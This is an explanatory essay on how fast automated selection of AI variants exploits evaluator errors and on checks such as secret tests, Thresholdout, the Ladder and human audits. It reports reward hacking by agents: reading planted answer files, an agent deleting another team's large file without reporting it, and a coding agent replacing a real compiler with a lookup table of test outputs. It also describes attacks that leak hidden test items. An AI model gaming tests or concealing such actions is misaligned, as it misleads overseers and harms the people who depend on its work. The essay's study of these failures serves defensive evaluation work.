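# Rotating evaluations and human audits as checks on fast automated selection of AI variants

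## How fast selection finds an evaluator's mistakes

Automated search improves an AI system by trial and selection. A program produces many versions of a prompt, a piece of code or an agent (an AI model that carries out a task in steps, using tools), scores each one, keeps the best and builds new versions from those. Language models have made this easier because they can write the new versions themselves. Researchers use the method to find better mathematical bounds, design agents and enter machine-learning competitions. Because the search selects by score, any mistakes in the scoring lead it to keep versions that score well because of them, along with versions that are really good, and it does so faster than anyone can read the results. Developers have several checks against this, but it is far from clear that they can keep up.

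### A small search loop

Suppose a mail-order shop uses an AI model to sort customers' emails into refunds, deliveries and everything else, and the model gets 70% of them right. The shop has 500 old emails that its staff have already sorted. A program uses a language model to write 50 rewordings of the sorting prompt, then tests the sorting model with each one on the 500 emails. It keeps the five rewordings that get the most right answers, generates ten new rewordings of each, and repeats the process with the new set.

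That cycle is a search loop. Each rewording is a variant, and the evaluator is whatever gives a variant its score, here the 500 emails and the staff's labels. The visible score is the one that decides which variants survive. Generation time is the time from scoring one set of variants to scoring the variants derived from them. If a round takes six minutes, the loop has a generation time of six minutes and a throughput of 500 variants an hour, or 1,000 in two hours.

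Now suppose that the refund emails in the file all came through one mailbox, which added a line about the returns desk at the bottom. One rewording happens to tell the model to read the last line first, and its score jumps to 80%. New mail has no such line, so the rewording does no better there than the others. Its instruction is an exploit, meaning a feature of a variant that raises the visible score without improving real performance, whether or not it is deliberate. The rewording is among the five survivors, so ten of the next 50 variants descend from it. If they inherit the instruction, they probably fill all five places in the following round. The exploit would then have spread from one variant to all 50 in two generations, or twelve minutes.

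Real loops run at comparable speeds. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) ran ShinkaEvolve, an open-source search program, on nine mathematical problems with a budget of $20 each. It completed 500 to 800 generations per problem in roughly ten hours, or about a minute and a few cents per generation. Loops that design agents are slower because the evaluator must run every agent on a set of questions, which typically costs $1 to $10 each time. Those searches score dozens of variants, while a cheap evaluator would allow thousands.

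Wahi (2026) argues in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that keeping high-scoring outputs can be enough to concentrate a system on its evaluator's errors, even if no part of the system represents those errors. Poor research methods can spread in much the same way through a science that rewards publication. Wahi's example comes from a production system in which a judge, meaning an AI model that scores the work of variants, graded the reasons another model gave for its findings. A change to the prompt raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had picked up vocabulary the judge favoured, and the model's precision in identifying defects had not changed. An evaluator's mistakes can also select against good features. In a separate incident, corrupted labels led a search to remove correct compliance rules from a prompt.

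Wahi points out that if an evaluator gives every output the same undeserved bonus, it still ranks the outputs correctly, so the bonus does not mislead selection. Errors do harm when they favour some variants over others. A variant can benefit from such an error by luck or through an exploit. The two look identical on a leaderboard but behave very differently as the search grows.

### Luck

If 1,000 rewordings would each get 70% of an endless supply of similar emails right, their scores on a particular set of 500 will still differ, because some happen to suit more of those emails than others. The standard error measures how far a score typically falls from 70% by chance. For accuracy *a* on *n* items it is √(a(1 − a)/n), so here it is √(0.7 × 0.3/500), or about 2 percentage points.

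A single variant's score is as likely to be too low as too high, but the search picks the highest score. If the errors are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the highest score among 1,000 equally good variants is on average 3.2 standard errors above their true accuracy. The winning rewording then scores about 76.6% when its true accuracy is 70%, a false gain of 6.6 points. Even ten variants are enough to produce a false gain of 3 points.

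This inflation grows slowly with the number of variants, N. It is at most √(2 ln N) standard errors, which is 3.7 for a thousand variants and 5.3 for a million.

The calculation also assumes that the variants err independently. In a search loop they usually don't, so the 6.6 points of inflation are closer to a worst case than to a forecast. Two rewordings with the same parent will mostly get the same emails right and the same emails wrong. If the file happens to be easy for that family, all their scores rise together, and only the emails on which they disagree affect their ranking. When every pair of variants has errors with correlation *r*, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − r). At a correlation of 0.75 the 6.6 points become 3.3, and at 0.9 they become about 2.

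Luck still distorts selection in practice. Gideoni and colleagues studied automated searches for scaffolds, the fixed sequences of model calls an agent uses to answer a question. The searches chose scaffolds by their accuracy on the 2024 papers of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Each candidate answered only about a hundred questions, including repetitions. On the 2025 papers, the chosen scaffolds lost more than 10% in accuracy. Harder questions probably explain some of that loss, since a simple hand-made method (asking the model several times and taking the most common answer) also lost about 5%. But the chosen scaffolds also lost accuracy when they were scored again on the 2024 questions, with ten repetitions instead of three, and harder questions cannot explain that drop.

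The drop is about as large as we would expect from picking the highest of many noisy scores. On 100 questions, the standard error is between 4.6 and 5 points for any accuracy from 30% to 70%, so the top scorer among 50 equally accurate scaffolds should score 10 or 11 points above its true accuracy. This comparison is rough because the questions repeat and the scaffolds resemble one another.

Some evaluators, such as a program that checks whether a set of circles fits inside a square without overlapping, give the same result every time. If a bad variant gets the top score from one of these, the cause is a flaw in the evaluator rather than luck.

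### Exploits

Suppose each variant has a small probability *p* of containing an exploit. The chance that one variant is clean is 1 − p, the chance that N independent variants are all clean is (1 − p)^N, and so the chance that at least one exploit turns up is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If p is 0.1%, or one variant in a thousand, someone who tries ten prompts by hand will almost certainly miss the exploit. The shop's two-hour search has a 63% chance of finding it. Reaching a 50% chance takes 693 variants, and reaching 95% takes about 3,000, or six hours at the shop's throughput.

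| Variants scored (N) | Inflation by luck, in standard errors | The same in points (500 items, 70% accuracy) | Chance of at least one exploit (p = 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 1% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 5.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 6.6 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 7.9 | over 99.9% |

Once an exploit appears, it still has to survive selection. One that adds 10 points will usually beat the luckiest of a thousand variants without an exploit, which gains 6.6 points by chance. One that adds 2 points may be hidden by noise for a while. The visible score reflects only how much an exploit adds, whether it is subtle, like the shop's instruction about last lines, or blunt, like a compiler that answers its tests from a lookup table.

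Variants with a common parent tend to carry the same exploit or none. This makes the chance that at least one variant has an exploit lower than the formula gives, but when one does appear, it tends to appear in many variants at once. An exploit in a single answer spoils only that answer, but Wahi notes that one in a shared prompt affects every later input. People can, however, read the prompt and restore the old version.

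### How often current models cheat

Nobody knows *p* for a given search loop in advance. The nearest public figures come from tests of how often AI agents cheat, which researchers call reward hacking. Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company, launched a public tracker with such a test on 1 December. The company also does private evaluations for AI laboratories but pays for the public ones itself. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test as having 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each version. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

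Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 20 models by the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest rate, 0.8%, and the company's cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol has a rate of 1.1%. Google's new Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen are much higher, at 8.0% and 18.6%. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports 4.1% for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. At the high end, Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

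A cheating rate of 0.8% is mostly reassuring for one agent doing one job, but the risk grows with the number of variants. The formula gives an even chance of at least one cheat among 87 variants, a 91% chance among 300, and a 98% chance among 500. At a rate of 4.1%, 17 variants are enough for an even chance. TechRadar quotes Gray Swan's own warning that "a rate that looks small still adds up to frequent dishonest actions".

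The 91% figure holds only if the risk is 0.8% in every scenario, but 0.8% is an average, and real risks vary between scenarios. An agent that cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would have the same average. A search loop run in that one scenario would find an exploit within a handful of variants, while a loop run in any of the others might never find one.

A second benchmark shows how much cheating varies by type of work. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested nine agents in ten categories of work for the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Except in software repair and flattery, each environment sets an assignment that plainly calls for honest work and plants a clue that leads to a forbidden shortcut. For example, an agent has to work out where a photograph was taken, and the picture's metadata points to a file with the coordinates. Noticing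 the clue does not count as cheating, but trying to read or use the file does. Overall cheating rates range from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. Claude Opus 5.5 did not cheat in five of the ten categories, but in mathematical research it tried to read or use the planted proof 62% of the time.

The rates also depend on details that have little to do with the model. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 averaged 41.6% across nine categories in Meta's own agent software and 96.6% in a general-purpose substitute. Cheating on a chess task fell sharply when Phan and colleagues changed one sentence of the prompt from asking the agent to beat the best chess algorithms to asking it to show its chess ability against other players. Adding "Don't cheat!" or asking the agent to do its own work often reduced cheating, though Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when asked to do its own work.

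None of these numbers measures the *p* of a search loop, and they err in both directions. Both tests are designed to tempt models to cheat. An ordinary evaluator may not leave an answer file within reach, in which case the true rate could be much lower. CheatBench also counts failed attempts, while a search loop rewards only exploits that work, and the difference can be large. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, first looked for cheating by OpenAI's o3 among unusually high-scoring runs, according to its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). When its staff then read every run of the affected tasks, they found far more cases, because many of the attempts had failed.

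However, the tests detect only the shortcuts that their designers thought of, and Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent didn't take the planted opportunities. Neither test would count the shop's rewording, which broke no rule and involved no forbidden step. Agents also cheat when nobody has planted an opportunity. The UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs when it measured the hacking skills of five somewhat older models, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. In IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's creators, said his team first noticed such shortcuts in a benchmark of freelance jobs, where an agent might fake a 3D rendering with an image generator.

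The published rates are probably best used as a guide to scale. The operators of a loop that scores thousands of variants could expect to see no exploits only if *p* were well below one in ten thousand. The lowest overall rate in either test, 0.8%, is 80 times that figure.

### Why a larger test cures only luck

Quadrupling the number of test items halves both the standard error and the inflation by luck. The shop would need about 22,000 sorted emails to bring the phantom gain for the best of 1,000 variants below one point. To get much of the benefit for less, Gideoni and colleagues recommend scoring every variant on a small set and then rescoring only the top fifth with more repetitions. They estimate that this costs half as much as using the larger set throughout. With this procedure and a more robust way of comparing scores, even random sampling found a scaffold that beat all those chosen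 by the usual method.

None of this removes an exploit. If the shop collects 22,000 emails from the same mailboxes, the refund emails will still carry the telltale line, and the rewording that relies on it will still score 80%. Scores for variants that don't use the line will settle closer to their true 70%, so the larger test makes the wrong variant more likely to win. Emails from a different source would expose the exploit, even without a larger test, because they lack the line.

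Developers therefore need checks that differ in kind from the visible test. A secret test, also called a held-out test, has contents the search cannot access. It exposes exploits through the transfer gap, which is a variant's visible score minus its score on a secret or fresh test. A refreshed test gets new items on a schedule or after a set amount of use, so the search has less time to adapt to any of them. A canary task is a planted task that an honest variant should fail or handle in a known way, so success on it signals an exploit or a fault. A panel of different judges uses several AI models to score the same work, in the hope that an exploit that works on one will not work on the others. The last check is the human audit, especially the spot-audit, in which a person closely inspects a few of the many variants.

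## How much a secret test reveals each time it is used

Imagine that the mail-order shop keeps another 500 sorted emails in a file the search cannot open, and a program reports only the share a variant gets right. For simplicity, suppose the only question is whether each email asks for a refund. Someone who has never read the emails fills in 1,000 answer sheets by tossing a coin. The best sheet will get about 57% right by luck. The coin-tosser then keeps every sheet that scored above 50% and makes a new one, using the most common answer among the kept sheets for each email. This combined sheet gets about 79% right. But it was made without any knowledge of what a refund email looks like, and the same procedure would get 50% on new mail.

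The trick works because the kept sheets score 1.8 points above chance on average, and a vote among about 500 of them adds up these small advantages. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe it as an attack on the leaderboards of machine-learning competitions and prove that its false gain grows in proportion to √(k/N), where k is the number of sheets and N, from here on, is the number of test items rather than variants. The gain from picking the best sheet grows only as √((ln k)/N).

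Keeping the test items secret stops a search from copying the answers, but every score still reveals some information about them. The amount revealed is called leakage and is measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

### Variants fixed in advance

The damage from each use of the test depends on whether the search can react to the scores. If a developer writes down all the variants before anyone draws the test items, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far luck can raise a single variant's score. The chance that the test score exceeds the true score by more than a margin r is at most exp(−2Nr²/B²), where N is the number of test items and B is the range of possible scores on one item (1 if answers are marked right or wrong).

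With M variants, the chance that at least one of them exceeds its true score by more than r is at most M times as large. Call the acceptable chance of failure β. Setting M × exp(−2Nr²/B²) equal to β and solving for r gives

r = B√((ln M + ln(1/β)) / 2N).

Certifying 1,000 variants (M = 1,000) to within 5 percentage points (r = 0.05) at 95% confidence (β = 0.05) takes about 2,000 items. A million variants would need only about 3,400, because the number of items depends on M only through its logarithm.

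### Variants chosen in response to earlier answers

In a search loop, the second variant depends on the first one's score. This means it isn't independent of the test, so Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply to it directly. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) uses a standard workaround, which is to count every variant the search might have produced.

The simplest loop keeps one current best variant and proposes one replacement per round. The evaluator reports only whether the replacement scored at least as well. If the loop's own random choices are fixed, there is only one possible first proposal. There are two possible second proposals, one for each answer to the first, then four possible third proposals, and so on. Over k rounds there are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(k−1) possible proposals, or 2^k possible variants including the one the loop started with.

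Only one path through this tree ever happens, but the whole tree exists before anyone draws the test. Every variant in it therefore counts as fixed in advance, and the earlier formula covers them all at once. Gallego rounds the count up to 2^(k+1), which leaves room for answers with more than two values. Substituting that for M gives

r = B√(((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / 2N).

Here k is the total leakage in bits, B is the range of scores on one item, N is the number of test items and β is the chance that the guarantee fails. An answer with A possible values adds log₂ A bits to k. With probability at least 1 − β, no variant that the loop scores has a test score more than r above its true score. This holds for any search method.

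With the same margin and confidence as before, the formula gives about 139,000 test items for 1,000 comparisons that each reveal one bit. That is 70 times as many as for 1,000 variants fixed in advance.

Real loops usually leak more than one bit per round. The shop's loop keeps five of 50 rewordings, and there are about 2.1 million ways to choose five from 50, so each round leaks up to 21 bits. Twenty rounds leak up to 420 bits, for which the bound requires about 59,000 emails. This is less than 139,000, although both searches score 1,000 variants, because the shop's loop fixes all 50 rewordings in a round before it receives any of that round's answers. If the evaluator also reported each exact score out of 500, about nine bits each, the requirement would rise above 1.2 million emails.

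Gallego applies the formula to a search that speeds up small programs for graphics chips. The search ran for ten rounds and scored each program on three configurations (settings such as the size of the problem). Even if the evaluator had returned only one bit per round, r would be 1.33B at 95% confidence, which is wider than the whole scale and so guarantees nothing. The real evaluator returned three numbers per round at up to 64 bits each, or up to 1,920 bits over the ten rounds, which puts r at 14.9B. Certifying the same search to within 0.1B would take about 530 configurations with one-bit answers and about 67,000 with the full numbers.

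The bound covers only the difference between a variant's score on the test and its score on the population the test came from. If the secret emails come from the same mailboxes as the visible ones, the bound still holds even though the exploit inflates both scores.

### Recognising the test items

Gallego proves that, for exact comparisons, a cleverer proof could lower the 139,000 by at most a constant factor if variants can recognise test items. The result assumes that a variant can sort the possible items into m equally common groups and raise or lower its performance on any group by an amount σ.

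A secret test of 48 emails from random months of the year is about the smallest case the theorem allows, with m = 12. The attacker writes a variant that does better than usual on January emails and worse by the same amount on February emails, and compares it with a plain variant. The result shows which of the two months has more emails in the test. After six such comparisons, which cover the whole year, the attacker writes a final variant that favours the more common month in each pair.

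Over all possible emails, the gains and losses cancel, so the final variant's true score is unchanged. Its test score rises by at least (σ/8)√(m/N) on average. If σ is half the scale, this lower bound is about 3 points out of 100, and the rise in Gallego's simulations is about 14. The attack uses m/2 comparisons, so the inflation grows as √(k/N), as in the upper bound.

The assumption is easy to satisfy with code, though it may look far-fetched for emails. A program can normally read the settings it runs under and branch on them, and the models in Gallego's chip experiments wrote such branches without being told to cheat.

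Test designers can make items harder to recognize by drawing them from a range too large to list. If variants can name at most L values, and the most likely value has probability μ, the expected score inflation is at most 2σL√(μ/N). A cryptographic program can cover the few standard moduli (the numbers that set its arithmetic) with a few branches, but a problem size drawn from 100,000 possibilities is hard to guess. A large range protects only against variants that name single values. In a simulation with 25,600 equally likely values, an attack that sorted them into broad ranges inflated the score more than 40 times as much as one that named them individually.

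### Using the test once

The surest way to limit leakage is to use the secret test as little as possible. *SoL-Pi* (2026) describes an automated search for cheaper ways to run AI agents, in which the held-out test runs only after the search has frozen its candidate. The results are never fed back into the search, and a candidate that fails is rejected without further improvement. In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026), an agent searched for good ways to combine economic forecasts, and the researchers built the held-out data, covering 2017 to 2025, only after it had finished. They warn that an agent with internet access could download or construct such data itself, so building the data after the search isn't enough on its own.

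Testing one frozen variant to a margin of 0.05 takes only about 600 items. But a rejection also reveals information about the test, so if the developers respond to each failure by running a new search, each attempt leaks one bit. After 20 attempts, the bound requires about 3,500 items. That is still far fewer than 139,000, because the leakage now grows with the number of finalists rather than with the thousands of variants they were selected from.

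A secret test used only at the end of the search catches exploits late. The shop's exploit spread through the whole set of variants in twelve minutes, but such a test would catch it only after the search had refined it for hours. A developer might therefore want to use a secret test during the search, and two well-studied methods allow this while leaking less information about the test.

### Noisy answers

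*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) compares how large a test must be to answer k questions accurately. The required size grows with the logarithm of k if the questions are fixed in advance. If questions depend on earlier answers, the required size grows in proportion to k when the answers are exact averages, but only in proportion to roughly √k when random noise is added to each answer.

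A test lasts longer when it reports less accurate scores, and the coin-tossed sheets show roughly why. With exact scores, each kept sheet has an advantage of about 1/√N. A vote among k sheets multiplies that advantage by √k, so the false gain is about √(k/N). Keeping this gain below a tolerance τ requires N to grow in proportion to k.

If noise of about size τ is added to every score, it is much larger than a sheet's chance advantage, so whether the coin-tosser keeps a sheet depends mostly on the noise. The average advantage of the kept sheets falls to about 1/(τN). The vote still multiplies this advantage by √k, so the false gain falls to about √k/(τN), which stays below τ once N reaches about √k/τ². Each score is off by no more than about the tolerance the developers had already accepted.

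That argument covers one attack, while the proof for every possible search relies on differential privacy, which was developed to protect personal records. A randomised algorithm is differentially private if changing any one record barely alters the probability of any output. A search that receives only such outputs cannot depend much on any particular test item, so it cannot overfit the test by much. The small dependences from k noisy answers also partly cancel, so their total grows as √k rather than k.

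The √k describes only how the number of test items grows with the number of answers, k, so adding noise may not save items in a small search. The 2015 formula multiplies √k by (log k)^(3/2)/τ^(5/2) and an unstated constant. If that constant is 1, the formula requires about a million items for 1,000 answers at a tolerance of 0.05, far more than the 139,000 for exact one-bit comparisons. Later proofs have tightened the formula, but the advantage of noise is clearest in very long searches.

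### Thresholdout

In a second paper, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, combine noise with a budget. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, handles each variant as follows:

1. Score the variant on the visible test and on the secret test.
2. Compare the difference between the two scores with a threshold, such as 4 points, after adding noise to the threshold.
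3. If the difference is below the threshold, return the visible score.
4. If it is above, return the secret score with noise added, and take one unit from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

The search already has the visible score, so the third step gives it only one new bit of information, that the transfer gap is small. The search gets a new number only when a variant has overfitted, meaning it fits the visible items better than it fits the population.

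That single-bit answer usually reveals less than one bit of information, because it is predictable. SparseValidate, a simpler algorithm from the same paper, answers only "pass" or "fail" and stops after a fixed number of failures. With 1,000 questions and at most ten failures, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible sequences of answers, so 78 bits are enough to identify one, compared with 1,000 bits if every answer could go either way. This lowers the bound for a margin of 0.05 from 139,000 items to about 12,000. Thresholdout benefits in the same way. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of questions it can answer accurately may grow exponentially with the size of the secret test, as long as the budget for failures grows more slowly than the square of that size.

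The researchers tested Thresholdout on made-up data with 10,000 attributes and random labels, so no method could truly beat 50% accuracy. Their procedure picked attributes that seemed to predict the label in both the training data and the held-out data (10,000 records each), then combined 500 of them into a classifier. Without Thresholdout, the reported accuracy was over 63% on both sets. With Thresholdout controlling access to the held-out data, the reported accuracy on that data stayed close to 50%. When the researchers gave 20 attributes a weak but real connection to the label, the procedure still found a good classifier. The experiment used less noise than the proof requires, so it shows that a practical version can work, but that version doesn't have the full guarantee.

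In a search loop, Thresholdout's weak point is probably its budget. Its guarantee covers many queries only if failures are rare, and selection makes them more common. An exploit that raises the visible score by 10 points creates a large gap between the visible and secret scores of every variant that inherits it. Once all 50 of the shop's variants have the exploit, a single round could use up a budget of 50. Thresholdout is therefore more useful as an alarm than for scoring variants. The operators should stop the loop after the first few failures, then find and remove the cause before restarting it.

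### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt aim to give an accurate score only to the best submission so far, rather than to every submission, because that is all a leaderboard needs. Their algorithm, the Ladder, reports only that score.

The organiser chooses a step size, say 0.05. The Ladder computes each new variant's score on the secret test. If the score beats the last reported best by more than the step, the Ladder reports it, rounded to the nearest multiple of 0.05. Otherwise it repeats the old best. A variant that just misses the threshold gets the same reply as one that scores far below it, so the coin-tosser can no longer tell which sheets scored slightly above 50%.

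The test leaks few bits because the step size limits how many improvements it can report. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best score can rise by 0.05 at most 20 times. All other replies repeat the one before, so a list of when each improvement came and what the new score was is enough to reconstruct every reply. Blum and Hardt show that with a step η and t submissions, the list fits in (1/η + 2) log₂(4t/η) bits. For a step of 0.05, that is about 358 bits after 1,000 submissions and 578 after a million, an increase of only about 60%.

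Blum and Hardt ran the voting attack on 4,000 hidden labels against both the Ladder and the method then used by Kaggle, a competition host, which reported scores to five decimal places. Kaggle's method soon gave strongly inflated scores, while the Ladder's scores stayed within the range that luck alone would explain, even after Blum and Hardt adapted the attack to it. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a competition on photo quality. The Ladder changed only a few places in the top ten, and none of the changes was statistically significant, so it did little harm to honest contestants.

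Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, found an attack that badly biases the original Ladder and proposed a version that adds noise to both the comparison and the reported score. The noise also improves the guaranteed limit on error. Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving that limit takes eight times as many test items with the original Ladder, about 5.7 times as many with the noisy one, and four times as many for variants fixed in advance.

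The Ladder suits a loop that has a single current best. A loop that keeps five of 50 variants also needs to rank the runners-up, and the Ladder gives no information about them. It would have to select variants by their visible scores and use the Ladder only to confirm that its leader is still improving on the secret test.

### More than one way to be best

The Ladder also relies on everyone agreeing on what "best" means. Developers often score a system on several criteria, such as accuracy, cost and safety, which different users weigh differently. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that these differences can undo the Ladder's protection.

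Suppose the shop tracks the error rates on refund emails and delivery emails. Its first variant gets 10% of refund emails and 90% of delivery emails wrong. The second gets 40% of both wrong, so it wins if the two count equally, with an average of 40% against 50%. The third gets 90% of refund emails and 10% of delivery emails wrong. Its average only ties with the first, but it is by far the best if only deliveries count. Each new variant is the best so far under some weighting, so a Ladder that must work for every weighting has to report each one.

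Allouah and Duchi define the frontier capacity as the length of the longest possible run of such records, each set by a fixed margin. With one criterion, it is small because the best score can improve by that margin only a limited number of times. When users may weight the criteria however they like, it grows exponentially with the number of criteria, d. Each record releases information about the hidden items, so a large frontier capacity gives an attacker many more chances to learn about them.

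The paper calls this result a phase transition. For a fixed accuracy and confidence, the test size that is enough in the worst case grows as log k for k submissions if d stays fixed, and as √k once d exceeds a constant times log k. In between, the required test size grows exponentially with d. Since √k is the general rate for noisy answers, the Ladder loses its special advantage at that point.

The theorem leaves the constant unspecified, so we can't use it to determine whether ten criteria are too many for a search of 1,000 variants. In one of Allouah and Duchi's simulations, 36 criteria were enough to reveal how lucky each of 4,095 random predictors had been on a test of 2,000 items. Reporting only the winner's name doesn't solve the problem either, since an attacker can recover hidden averages from a series of well-chosen contests, and the √k penalty remains. It does help to let users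 compare variants on only one criterion at a time, because the penalty then reaches √k only when there are about as many criteria as submissions.

Allouah and Duchi then attacked saved results from four real language-model benchmarks. They paired two good models with complementary strengths and built thousands of random routers, each of which sends some questions to one model and the rest to the other. After submitting all the random routers, they built a final router that took the majority vote of those that looked promising from the feedback. They ran 250 trials per benchmark, each with a new random split of the questions into a reused test and a fresh one.

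They compared two kinds of feedback, both of which reported scores only when a submission made some form of progress. Single-score feedback reported a router's average only when it set a new record. Profile feedback reported a router's score on every criterion unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all of them and better on at least one. In the table, the gap is the largest difference during a trial between the best score reported on the reused test and the best score on the fresh one. The figures are 90th percentiles, so one trial in ten did worse. A false winner is a final router that ranked first against the genuine models on the reused test but not on the fresh one.

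| Benchmark | Criteria | Reused items | Submissions | Gap in points, profile / single score | False winners, profile / single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 32,768 | 6.4 / 3.9 | 93.2% / 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 2,048 | 10.5 / 7.2 | 88.4% / 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 32,768 | 4.6 / 2.0 | 99.2% / 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 32,768 | 11.9 / 3.5 | 100% / 61.2% |

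No final router ranked first on the fresh questions in any trial, so every first place on a reused test was false. The amount of feedback explains much of the difference. On HELM Lite, profile feedback released the scores of about 13,000 random routers per trial, while single-score feedback almost never released any. Some of each gap is sampling error, especially on LiveBench, where the reused test had only 204 questions.

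Single-score feedback still did badly on three of the four benchmarks. It reported every new record, however small, whereas the Ladder requires a clear improvement. When Allouah and Duchi set a minimum margin of half a point on HELM Capabilities, the rate of false winners fell from 56.0% to 8.4% with single-score feedback, but only from 93.2% to 66.8% with profile feedback. Larger margins lowered both rates further but also hid real improvements.

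### Attacks and ordinary searches

The bounds and the attacks both concern the most a search could extract from a test, and most searches aren't designed to extract that much. A developer with fewer than 139,000 items has no guarantee that a score is accurate, but it may still be accurate. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) gives an extreme example. By 2024 the organisers of the ARC Prize, a competition built on abstract puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. Even at one bit per score, Gallego's formula gives a margin nearly six times as wide as the whole scale. The organisers acknowledged a risk of overfitting, but the formula doesn't measure how much occurred.

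A secret test may reveal less in practice than in the worst case. A language model that rewrites a prompt normally searches for better instructions, and there is no obvious reason it would take a majority vote of coin tosses. Blum and Hardt suggest that people often imitate the Ladder without knowing it, because they react mainly when a submission clearly beats their previous best. That would fit a review of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions, which found little severe overfitting. Allouah and Duchi's results make this explanation less reassuring for developers who follow many criteria, but they don't show how often the problem arises in ordinary development.

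Automated loops probably learn more from a secret test than Kaggle's contestants do, but less than a deliberate attacker would. They react to every answer, thousands of times over, and their evaluators often return far more than one bit. Operators can measure the resulting overfitting directly by keeping a second secret test from the same source unused during the search, then scoring the final variant on both. With 2,000 items in each test and an accuracy near 70%, a difference of more than about 3 points is unlikely to be chance.

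## What secret tests have caught and missed in automated searches

In most recent experiments on automated search, researchers run the search against a visible test, stop it, and then score the results on a secret test. The secret scores can't influence the search, so the secret test's reliability is limited only by its items. These tests have caught many variants with misleading visible scores, but some bad variants have passed them too.

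### Programs that pass their visible tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks. The reference solutions range from about 1,500 lines for a parser for a common data format to about 110,000 lines for an operating-system kernel. For each task, the agent receives a written specification, some skeleton code and a set of visible tests it can run as it works. Each visible test checks one feature. The secret tests check combinations of features but require nothing outside the specification. In the database task, for example, separate visible tests cover joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups, while a secret test might require all three in one query. On average, a task has 59 visible tests and 93 secret ones, and the reference solution passes them all.

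Zhao and colleagues compared three search loops, which differ in how they choose which version of the program to work on next. AIDE keeps a tree of versions and builds on the one with the highest visible score. Linear keeps revising the latest version and returns the last one. Autoresearch also works in a single line but keeps the version with the best visible score so far. The researchers ran these loops with OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenCode, an open-source agent that they paired with models from several other companies. The roughly 2,000 runs cost $38,904.

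Most combinations of agent and loop ended with almost full marks on the visible tests, but their scores on the secret tests were lower and far more varied. The worst transfer gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. The 90th percentile of the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in task size, though size explains only about a fifth of the variation.

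Weaker models had larger gaps between their visible and secret test scores, even though their visible scores nearly matched those of stronger models. A developer who switched to a cheaper model and checked only the visible tests would probably miss the larger gap.

None of the three loops was reliably safer than the others. Claude Code had a gap of 43 to 48 points with each. Codex scored best on the secret tests with AIDE and had its largest gap with Autoresearch, while OpenCode had its largest gap with AIDE.

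The gap also persisted with more searching. With Codex and Claude Code, the typical gap grew in the later steps, and the worst cases often got worse.

An earlier study by the same team, which Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix, followed searches for 100 steps. Its main tasks were 43 small programs for graphics chips. The visible score was the speed of the program by itself, and the secret score was the speed of training a whole AI model with that program in place. The share of tasks with a visible improvement exceeded the share with a real one by 26.4 percentage points after ten steps and by 57.8 after 100. Some of these failures may be harmless, because a program that takes up little of the training time can become much faster without noticeably speeding up training.

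The team also asked the model to review its own search history for signs that it was exploiting the benchmark. On the chip programs, two of the four versions of this review lowered the rate of visible gains without real ones from 78.5% to about 60%, and the other two did not help. On a second benchmark, the rate rose from 44.1% to 64.8% with one of the versions that had helped on the chip programs.

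### The compiler that looked up its answers

The clearest exploit in SpecBench comes from the task of writing a C compiler, a program that translates C source code into instructions a processor can run. Codex, working under AIDE, first wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines. It passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the secret ones, so the visible score only slightly overstated how well it worked.

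Later in the same search, Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, a standard compiler already on the machine, and stored what each one printed in a 2,900-line table. The new "compiler" computed a short fingerprint of the source code it received, looked up the fingerprint in the table, and produced a program that printed the stored output, all without compiling the source. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the secret ones.

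AIDE chose the table over an earlier, genuine compiler because the table scored 97% on the visible tests and the compiler scored 53%. The search discarded a useful program for a worthless one, and a longer run would have built on the table. A secret test reverses the choice, because the compiler scores 43% on it and the table scores 0%. Comparing two finalists this way leaks only one bit about the secret test. But someone has to save the compiler, because a secret test run only on the final winner can reject the table but can't recover the compiler.

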